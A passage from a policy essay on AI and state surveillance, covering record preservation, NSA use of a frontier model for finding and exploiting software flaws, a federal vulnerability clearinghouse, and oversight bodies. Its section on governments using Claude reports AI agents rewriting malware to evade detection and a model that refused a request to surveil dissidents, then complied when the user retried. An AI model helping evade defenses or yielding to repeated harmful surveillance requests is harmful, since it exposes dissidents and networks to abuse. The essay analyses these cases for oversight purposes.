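The reports also count only requests. They omit records that a company volunteers under the 2015 act, and they could not include records that an agency buys. Companies could eventually volunteer more records than agencies request, because providers find so much suspicious activity themselves. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. Users appealed 398,000 of those bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. If it had reported every banned account to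 the government, agencies would have received files on millions of accounts, including the 42,000 whose bans it later reversed.

### Can anyone demand data that a provider never stored?

Privacy advocates often advise companies to keep less data. Pfefferkorn sums up the reason as "if you keep it, they will come". Google has shown that the advice can work. After years of receiving warrants for location data, it moved users' location histories from its own servers to their phones, so a similar warrant today would produce nothing. A provider that deletes a conversation as soon as it has answered would also have nothing to hand over if police asked for it a week later.

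Deletion protects only past conversations, and only if nobody has told the company to keep them. Under the Stored Communications Act, an investigator seeking a warrant can ask a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. A conversation that Anthropic would have deleted after 30 days could therefore survive for about seven months. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts, more than three times the number of accounts covered by the requests it received for content.

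A court can order preservation on a much larger scale. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order lasted until late September. *Navigating the Carpenter Trap* (Warren, 2026) presents a defense lawyer's concern that the order created a huge pool of private conversations that police might try to search. No security agency had asked for that pool, and OpenAI's privacy promises did not prevent its creation. The order did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to keep.

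Even those customers have no guarantee that their future conversations will stay private. With a wiretap order, police can have a company copy a suspect's communications as they happen. To issue the order, a judge must find probable cause and find that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. Federal hacking crimes are among the offenses that qualify. Section 702 directives also cover future messages. A model has to process a prompt to answer it, so the text passes through the provider's computers even if the provider never saves it.

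American law is less clear about whether a court can make a company redesign its product. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. A regulator that could require "enhanced logging", as Rasser proposes, would have a more direct way to make a provider start keeping records.

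Anthropic and OpenAI now offer to let customers keep the records in their own storage, which changes whom an agency has to ask. Investigators who want the hospital tester's prompts could serve a warrant on the security firm. The firm would know about the demand and could challenge it, whereas a provider under a gag order might have to hand over the prompts without telling anyone. Anthropic already encourages agencies to go to the customer first. An agency could also approach the cloud company that hosts the files, but if only the firm holds the encryption keys, the cloud company can't produce readable text.

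The United Kingdom has broader powers to make companies keep data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can require a telecommunications operator to store records of who communicated, when and by what means for up to 12 months. These records do not include the content of messages. The act defines "telecommunications operator" very broadly. A minister can also order an operator to maintain the technical ability to comply with warrants. A senior judge must approve both kinds of order, as well as warrants to intercept messages, and the company usually may not reveal that it has received an order or warrant.

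In early 2025, news organizations reported that Britain had used this power to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted cloud backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. The act's definition seems likely to cover AI providers, though no court has decided whether it does. If it does, a British minister could try to make a provider keep activity records or weaken a storage system designed so that the provider itself cannot read what is stored.

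## Whether early access to models strengthens government hacking and surveillance

The law on records, which protects people who type prompts into a model, does little for someone whose phone or network an agency uses a model to hack, since that person may never have used one. That person's risk depends on whether officials who examine a new model can also use it against a target, and on what the government does with the software flaws that companies report to it.

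### One agency that defends and attacks

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and also collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into networks abroad. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking. All this work depends on finding flaws in the same products, because a foreign ministry and the Pentagon may both run Windows. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, the Pentagon becomes safer, but the NSA loses a way into the ministry once the ministry installs the update.

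Early access to a new model helps with both defense and attack. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026), the NSA's chief said the model broke into almost all of them within hours. The agency would much rather learn this from its own testers than from an attack by a foreign spy service with a similar model a few months later.

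Anthropic offered Mythos to selected institutions to help them build defenses, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The NSA began by using it this way on its own systems, then moved on to Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* describes a June *Financial Times* report in which anonymous sources said the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", with about half a dozen Anthropic staff working inside the agency. TechRepublic describes the same report more cautiously, saying the NSA was exploring such use. If the sources are right, the agency went from defensive to offensive use of the same model within a few months.

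The public does not know whether the NSA told Microsoft about every flaw the model found or kept the most useful ones for itself. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that officials did not disclose which bugs the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of them.

The NSA was already using Mythos when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, so its access did not come from the order. The order's 30-day review would also give the agency access to other companies' new models before the banks and software makers that would use them to fix security flaws. Whether the agency may use those models against a target depends on the framework's rule on use, and the framework has not been published.

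### Who sees a flaw reported to Gold Eagle

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle, and participation is voluntary. It collects reports of flaws that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates and decides which flaws need fixing first.

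Suppose the hospital's tester finds a zero-day in the remote-login software that thousands of organizations use. The tester's firm can report it directly to the software's maker without telling the government. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes how the flaw may pass through several organizations if the tester's firm reports it to Gold Eagle instead. Gold Eagle sends selected reports to VINCE, an online system where analysts and software makers work on a flaw together. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988, runs VINCE, which CISA already used for its own disclosure program.

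People at Gold Eagle, analysts at Carnegie Mellon and the maker may all know about the flaw before the maker has fixed it. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run Gold Eagle, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. No public document shows whether NSA staff can read the reports.

The Defense Department also sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the analysts. K&L Gates notes that such institutes must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which may conflict with what a company expects when it reports a flaw in confidence. But the law firm also sees an advantage, because these institutes must stay independent and free of conflicts of interest so that companies can trust them with secrets.

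The order does not forbid agencies from using a reported flaw to break into a system. According to K&L Gates, the administration had published no rules by the end of July on how it would share or protect what companies submitted. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, still suggested only that contract terms or future policies might protect what participants submitted.

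The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to a prohibition. Its list of permitted government uses of shared information includes protecting networks and preventing deaths, but not gathering foreign intelligence. A government lawyer could probably justify an operation against a terrorist group under that list, but would struggle to justify routine spying on a foreign ministry. The act is still a weak barrier. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's system qualifies for the act's protections, and Congress has lately extended the act only for short periods.

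A violation would also be hard to prove. An analyst who has read that the remote-login software mishandles passwords could point a model at that part of the code and find the flaw again within hours, and the agency's records would show an independent discovery.

Gold Eagle may never receive enough reports of software flaws for this to matter much. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that he doubted anyone would see it as the first place to report a flaw. Most people will continue to tell the software's maker. But the flaws that are reported to Gold Eagle will tend to be the ones that need national coordination. A flaw that affects thousands of hospitals needs it because so many systems are exposed, which also makes the flaw valuable to a spy.

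### A target for thieves

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, worries more about thieves than about the NSA. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she asks why anyone would hack a thousand organizations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". She has reason to doubt the government's security practices, because CISA, one of the agencies in charge, had left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

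The longer repairs take, the more unfixed bugs a thief would find. Moussouris counted 97 fixes for the nearly 1,600 valid bugs that Anthropic had reported to software makers. She also told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon group has too few analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service sees the same danger of theft in the order's wider plans to put details of AI models and data on cyber threats together in federal systems.

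In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including one for a Windows flaw that the agency had exploited for years. Microsoft had released an update to fix the flaw a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and displayed a demand for payment. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run public health services in England.

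A stolen exploit is more dangerous than a stolen description of a bug because the thief can use it immediately. Gold Eagle could therefore delete working exploits as soon as the software maker has reproduced the bug. It has not published a policy on this.

### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to have a vulnerability repaired or use it for attack ("equities" means the interests at stake). For years the NSA's director made that choice alone, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*. The modern process grew out of an order that President Bush issued in 2008.

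A charter the White House published in 2017 sets out how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw. An agency that learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about what to do, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, but also Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security. It weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. If it chooses disclosure, the government should tell the product's maker within seven business days where possible. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has not disclosed.

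The public can check very little of this. In 2015 the NSA announced that it told companies about more than 90% of the serious flaws it found. But current and former officials said the agency often used a flaw in its own attacks before disclosing it, according to a report carried by the Lincoln Daily News. Even if the percentage is accurate, this practice could leave hospitals exposed for months. The researcher Jason Healey estimated that the NSA's stockpile held only dozens of flaws, Fortune (2016) reported. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported on the first public count, which showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but the number it kept is secret.

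The charter's test applies to a flaw regardless of how it was found, so an NSA analyst who finds a Windows zero-day with Mythos should submit it like any other. But the board could struggle with the volume of submissions, because Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks. If agencies submitted 2,000 a year and the board spent half an hour on each, its members would need about 25 full working weeks. They would have to approve most disclosures in bulk or leave many flaws in a queue while agencies remained free to study them.

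The disclosure rules are less clear for flaws the government learns about through a company. Under the charter, nondisclosure agreements with private partners can limit what the government reveals. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* quotes a critic, Crocker, who calls this problematic because such agreements are reportedly very common. The government's access to new models under Executive Order 14409 also comes with nondisclosure requirements. These are probably meant to protect the developer's own secrets, but a loosely written agreement could also cover flaws the model finds in other companies' software. The NSA could then argue that it is not allowed to tell Microsoft about a hole in Windows. One sentence excluding such flaws from the agreement would prevent this, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework contains one.

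AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a typical stockpile within a year. If an agency held 50 flaws, outsiders would find about three. That estimate predates models that can search an operating system in a day. If the yearly rate rose to 50%, outsiders would find 25, and each discovery might mean that a hostile state had found the same way into American hospitals. The NSA could make legitimate use of early access by running a new model against the products in its stockpile and disclosing whatever flaws the model found easily. It could also use the results to decide which flaws to exploit quickly, before they stopped working.

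### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The regulations also restrict what researchers may publish before a fix is ready, and forbid them to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in its widely used Log4j software. When the ministry learned of the flaw from someone else, it suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

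There is good evidence that the reports reach Chinese intelligence. *Sleight of Hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), traces how the ministry shares the reports with the national emergency response center. The center's partners include a contractor that works with the military and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

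The evidence that hackers then used the reports is circumstantial. In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft observed that China-based groups had used more zero-days over the previous year and thought the increase likely reflected the rule's first full year in force. The increase may have had other causes, such as hackers growing more skilled, and neither publication traced a particular flaw from the ministry's database to an intrusion. Still, an intelligence agency with access to a stream of unfixed flaws would probably use some of them.

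| | China's rule | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of network products, within 48 hours | Nobody |
| Who receives reports | The industry ministry | A clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department |
| Access for intelligence agencies | Documented | Not public |
| Procedure for choosing between repair and use | None known | The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which may not cover every flaw |

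The two systems are most alike in structure. Both governments collect flaws before anyone has fixed them, and both have an intelligence agency close to the process. They are less alike on compulsion, because an American firm that distrusts Gold Eagle can ignore it without penalty, while Chinese companies must keep reporting. That choice also restrains the US government, since software makers would stop reporting flaws if they learned that the NSA was using them to attack people.

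This offers Americans only limited reassurance. After the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, an AI company may doubt that a federal request is truly optional. A few companies with the best models can also find flaws on a scale that used to take an entire national industry, so even a voluntary scheme with five participants could collect a great many of them.

Voluntary sharing can also reveal flaws to foreign governments. Microsoft gives some security companies details of flaws before it releases updates. In August 2025, after a hacking campaign against its SharePoint software, news organizations reported that Microsoft had stopped giving sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. An American hub that shared early warnings with foreign partners would face the same problem.

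### Governments that used Claude for surveillance

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives the most detailed public account of states using AI models for surveillance and hacking. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote any that was detected until the products missed it. The group also took over companies that ran hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' phones and laptops.

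The surveillance cases involve less hacking and more office work. The table gives five of them.

| Who used Claude | What they did with it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A likely consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | Designed a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write a file on any phone number | Anthropic banned the account, but the agency runs the system on local models |
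| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected identities; analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts | Anthropic banned 16 accounts; the extension was already in use |
| Users linked to Chinese police and state security | Wrote daily briefings on dissidents, named 10 private citizens for "control" and asked for the route of a protest march in Vancouver | Claude refused one request, then complied when the user tried again |
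| A likely contractor for Chinese state security | Profiled Uyghurs in Syria and drafted messages to recruit informants | Claude declined some requests, including one for covert interrogation |
| An account linked to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor | Sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by place, group and political leaning | Anthropic banned the account at the pilot stage |

The Malian case shows how easily software can remove a legal protection. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records. The consultant asked for a version that compiled files on phone numbers without checking for a warrant and kept the results indefinitely, and Claude helped build it. Before, an official who wanted to break the rule would have needed several engineers to cooperate, any of whom might have objected or told others.

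In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often agreed to write the surveillance software. A request to collect names from web pages looks like ordinary programming even when it serves surveillance, just as the hospital tester's legitimate requests look like an attack.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks AI has made surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments watch (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Anthropic describes a Chinese office that monitors religious groups and now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. A state that once had the resources to watch only a few hundred dissidents can now also watch their less prominent friends.

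All the surveillance cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are weaker than the Mythos-class models. The governments opened accounts and broke the rules; they did not get Claude by overseeing Anthropic. The cases are therefore strong evidence of what states do with capable models, but they do not support the claim that a testing program gives states the means to do it.

The Malian case does provide evidence for another kind of visibility, in which companies can see what their customers are doing. The public learned about the Malian system because a company had this ability, and journalists and human rights groups would have had great trouble discovering it from outside. The company's monitoring depended on records of users' activity, the kind of record that privacy advocates want companies to delete. Newer systems that send alerts to the customer would have sent an alert about a police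 unit's surveillance to the police unit itself.

Company monitoring has large gaps, though. Anthropic can monitor only the use of Claude, and Klein has watched users move to open models when Claude's safeguards became too much trouble. Anthropic also chooses what to publish, and American agencies do not appear in its published surveillance cases. They may not have used Claude in comparable ways, they may work in classified systems that Anthropic's investigators cannot see, or their contracts may permit what they do.

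### Limits in contracts

A company can try to settle these questions before it sells a model to an agency. Anthropic tried this with the Defense Department, and the attempt ended in a public dispute. In February 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract, and the department labeled it a supply chain risk. The ban extended to contractors doing defense work, according to CPO Magazine. Anthropic sued, and the department then signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

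The dispute was over whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. The Pentagon argued that Congress and elected officials should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This argument is serious, since few people would want an arms maker to choose a country's wars. Anthropic replied that the law has fallen behind, since a contract permitting every lawful use would let agencies run its models on the data they buy about Americans.

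Anthropic's restriction applied to domestic surveillance, a narrower scope than some of its admirers assumed. The company said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The NSA's reported use of Mythos against foreign targets would not violate the restriction, which helps explain how Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court while its engineers worked inside the NSA.

OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon but wrote limits into the agreement. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three, which bar mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. In July, the company published the principles behind these limits. The principles also apply to police work.

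OpenAI's commitment not to support "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection, analysis or monitoring leaves agencies considerable room. An agency that bought location data on a million Americans, with its lawyers' approval and some internal rules, could say that its program was both authorized and constrained. OpenAI's stricter clauses rule out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people, as well as retaliating against anyone for exercising their rights. An agency that used a model to work out who attends a certain mosque and then put those people on a watchlist would clearly break the clause on sensitive traits.

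The ban on mass surveillance covers a government's own population and others within its territory, so it does not protect a German in Berlin from mass surveillance by the NSA. OpenAI also declines to rule out intelligence or offensive military operations as a category, because it says the same capability can serve attack or defense depending on the purpose. That is especially true of cyber-capable models, but without such an exclusion the principles place no special restriction on hacking.

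Enforcement is harder still. OpenAI suggests audit logs, misuse classifiers and access for government overseers in high-risk deployments, but accepts that in highly sensitive settings its own visibility "may appropriately be limited". A company that cannot see how an agency uses its model has to rely on the agency's inspectors to notice a breach. OpenAI also expects its decisions to build up like case law, but it promises only to share the lessons internally.

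### Would agencies have the tools anyway?

A testing program may hardly change what agencies can do if they can buy, build or download cyber-capable models. Much of the evidence supports this argument. The NSA had Mythos before the review existed. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service reports that it directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum requires the systems agencies adopt to operate within the law, but its goal is wide use. OpenAI has also arranged access to its cyber models for eight allied governments, including Australia, Japan and Germany, and for EU institutions.

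Agencies with less money also have options. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has used Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, to find new vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026) describes GrayKey, a commercial tool that police can buy to extract data from phones, and its newer features, which preserve data that an iPhone would otherwise delete. Consumer chatbots can also help plan surveillance. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. The requests were chosen to show what the chatbot might produce, so the result does not measure how often it agrees to such requests in general.

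The reply is convincing about who has the tools. A police force that wants to profile protesters gains nothing from the NSA's review of a new model, and abolishing the review would not stop the profiling.

It is less convincing about timing. A zero-day is most useful before the product's maker knows of it, and makers now fix many flaws at once. Microsoft's September update fixed roughly 972, a record, according to Schneier on Security. As flaws last for less time, a head start of a few weeks becomes more valuable. An agency with a month's exclusive access to a model competes only with the developer to find flaws, whereas a customer who buys the model on release day competes with every defender who bought it that day.

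An agency also cannot buy the reports that Gold Eagle collects. If the NSA could read them, it would learn what dozens of companies had found with their own models and money, and which flaws defenders did not yet know about.

The terms of access may also differ. An agency that buys a model from OpenAI accepts restrictions on surveillance, though these are imperfect. When an agency receives a model for testing, the terms are those of the unpublished framework, and the agency may get a version with the safeguards turned off, as AISI did in July. If the framework doesn't restrict surveillance, the agency could have more freedom in using a model it received for testing than one it bought.

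How the agency gets access would then matter a good deal. If its testers used the model on the developer's servers, the developer could see their activity, and no intelligence agency would want to reveal its foreign targets to a company. If the agency ran a copy of the model on its own classified machines, the developer could not see how the agency used it, and the agency would still have the copy after the 30 days unless someone made sure the agency deleted it.

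## Laws, courts and public reports as limits on the agencies

A developer cannot see how an agency uses a copy of a model on classified machines, and the hospital's tester cannot see which agencies still keep a record of a false alarm about the hospital job. Both depend on rules that bind the agencies, and on someone with enough access and independence to enforce them. The table shows how the main proposed safeguards would affect each of the two routes to surveillance.

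| Safeguard | User-data route | Tools route | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit and ban on passing data on | Keeps a report about hacking away from unrelated investigations | Keeps a model received for testing out of operations | Inspectors general, courts |
| Warrant for named records | Requires evidence before officials read prompts | Covers hacking inside the United States, not abroad | Judges |
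| Deletion date | Removes cleared users from government files | Removes test copies of models | Inspectors general |
| Notice | Lets a user contest a false alarm | Very little | Courts |
| Court review of restrictions on models | Gives officials less leverage over a provider that refuses them data | Gives officials less leverage over a developer that limits an agency's use of its model | Federal courts |
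| Congressional override | The same | The same | Congress |
| Expiry clause | Makes Congress reconsider powers to collect data | Makes Congress reconsider agencies' early access | Congress |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes misuse of records | Exposes misuse of models and flaws | Inspectors general, review boards, courts |
| Publication | Shows how many people's records officials receive | Shows how many models and flaws agencies hold | Congress, the press, voters |

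Most of these rules would protect the tester more than they would protect someone whose network an agency breaks into. The FBI generally needs a warrant to hack a computer in the United States, but judges don't approve individual NSA operations against foreign networks. On the tools route, the limits depend mainly on inspectors, legislators and the agency's own employees.

### Purpose limits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lists permitted uses, but these extend to fraud and trade secrets. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal files more generally. It bars an agency from sharing a person's file without consent, but an agency can often get around this by announcing a "routine use" in advance. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it usually wouldn't cover a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint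 No. 3*, argues that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

Census law is much stricter. The Census Bureau may not give a person's answers to another agency, courts cannot subpoena them, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. Congress could write a similar rule for reports that name a model's users, but it could also repeal the rule later. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census data for the war, and the next year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A regulator could avoid this risk by not collecting names.

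A total ban on sharing data would be dangerous if a regulator learned that a gang was about to attack a hospital. An exception for imminent harm would let the regulator share what it knew with little loss of privacy, provided officials recorded each transfer for an inspector to review.

A purpose limit on the tools route would bar an agency from using a model in operations if it received the model for testing. This would do little harm to security, because an agency that wants the model for operations can buy it on terms the developer has accepted. The unpublished framework may already contain such a limit.

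### Warrants, deletion and notice

A rule for purchased data would change more than a new warrant rule for prompts, which would mostly confirm what the Stored Communications Act probably requires already. Guariglia urges Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying digital data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it did not become law. Its main drawback is that it would hinder early investigations, when agents have a lead but not yet probable cause.

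Deletion dates protect people whose records never come before a judge. For example, once the provider cleared the hospital's tester, every agency that received the alarm could have 30 days to delete it. The rules for Section 702 data already require deletion, though usually only after years. Agencies would be somewhat less able to recognize an attacker who returns after the deadline, so they could keep technical details, such as the addresses of hostile servers, and delete the names of people they had cleared. Deletion can also destroy evidence of an agency's misconduct, so an agency should keep the log of who searched the data longer than the data itself.

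Federal wiretap law generally requires notice to the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the wiretap ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. A similar delay in telling AI users that they have been reported would avoid warning a criminal gang during an investigation, and would still let a security tester who was reported by mistake contest the report eventually.

Officials can fail for years to give required notice without anyone finding out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, government lawyers assured the Supreme Court that prosecutors would tell defendants when evidence came from Section 702, so that somebody could challenge the program. Prosecutors had not told any defendant by then. They gave the first notice in October 2013, eight months after the Court dismissed the case. Notice is even harder when an agency uses hacking tools, because telling the target would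 end the operation. The closest practical substitute is to tell the software's maker about the flaw the tool exploits.

### Orders that restrict a model

Conner, of the Center for American Progress, would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These conditions would apply whichever legal power the president used and also cover open-weight models. Conner describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

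Court review would fill a gap. The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reportedly rested in part on the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge an agency in court. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but not an ordinary claim that the department had acted without good reason.

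A judge can review an order after it takes effect, so review need not slow the response to an emergency. Later review might not have helped much in June, because the controls lasted only 18 days. The stronger reason for review is that officials would know they might have to justify an order with evidence, so using one to punish a company for refusing to hand over a customer's records would be riskier.

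Congress's power to override an executive action is limited, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it can do so only by passing a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution. If an order instead expires unless Congress approves it, the president has to find the votes. Rasser's proposal is milder, because an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the agency justified it in writing, which lets the agency renew its own order.

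Collection under Section 702 has continued after the law expired, so an expiry clause should also end existing approvals, perhaps after a short wind-down period. Expiry clauses suit powers to restrict models or collect data better than they suit the legal protection for companies that share warnings, because a lapse in that protection could leave hospitals without those warnings.

### Employees who report abuse

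If a supervisor told an analyst to point a test model at a foreign ministry, the logs might show only another test. The analyst would know it wasn't one, but might lose their career for reporting it. Most civil servants who suffer retaliation can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, while employees of intelligence agencies have to use an inspector general or other internal channels. Presidents can now dismiss the people who run both routes. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear a fired board member's case the day after it upheld presidents' power to remove members of independent agencies.

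People who work for AI companies need protection too. California law covers employees of large developers who report certain catastrophic risks, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers nationally. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for new law. However, they listed whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserve attention, while their minimum demands were binding standards, independent audits and respect for state laws.

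An employee who makes a report may disclose more than necessary, which is a security risk. Congress can reduce that risk by protecting reports made to people with security clearances, but this works only if those people can act on what they hear.

### Requests for the rules

On August 4, the day White House staff went through the framework with AI companies, five Democratic senators asked the administration how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict its development, release, export or customers (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Senator Gillibrand's office announced the letter in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They said a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework" (MeriTalk).

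More requests followed, including the September letter from ARI and other advocates. On October 6, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the framework.

Republicans have also asked questions, but about the companies. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes a letter he sent to the treasury secretary after the Hugging Face break-in. Banks encouraged the administration to seek more visibility into unreleased models. Congress could satisfy both sides with one law that required companies to report more to the government and the government to publish the rules for using those reports.

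Secrecy may also weaken the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry feared companies outside the briefing would not volunteer, because they knew too little about the process. Publishing the definition of a covered model and the rule on use would help, and the tests could stay secret.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the obvious candidate to enforce these rules on surveillance. This federal board was designed to have five members and can read classified files. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits it with a major role in exposing violations of Section 702.

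The board now has one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who works part-time. In 2025 Trump fired Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair had already planned to leave. The board needs three members to do business. Without them, The Record reports, it cannot open or close projects, though its staff can continue work it has already approved. LeBlanc told Just Security that Williams may issue statements in her own name but not guidance or reports from the board.

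A judge ruled the firings unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July while it considered the appeal. The case was evidently still open in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, asked the court to protect the board.

The fired members' position had weakened by then. Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, ended a 90-year-old arrangement under which Congress could shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. The ruling also undermines Rasser's plan to protect a new AI regulator by giving its leaders fixed, staggered terms, because a president could dismiss them before their terms ended.

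The board's staff still do some useful work. The FBI agreed to release significant parts of its internal policies on publicly available information for a November 2025 staff report, according to the preface reproduced in beSpacific's *Use Of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025). MLex's *US privacy board details AI tools used by FBI in counterterrorism efforts* notes that the report also disclosed that the FBI uses private vendors' AI tools on such data. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a later report that found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and clarity.

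The staff's April 2026 report on Section 702 was friendlier to the agencies. It warned that agents who searched too rarely for Americans' information might miss threats. Williams, the board's only member, also published an article urging Congress to renew the program. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the staff report "a BethCLOB report". The report's warning may be correct, but a board with one member has nobody to write a dissent. A study of how the NSA uses the models it tests would probably count as a new project, which the board can't start until it has two more members.

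### Inspectors general, judges and committees

Inspectors general work inside departments and can read files that outsiders never see. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The surveillance court had approved all four applications because its judges had only the FBI's account of the facts.

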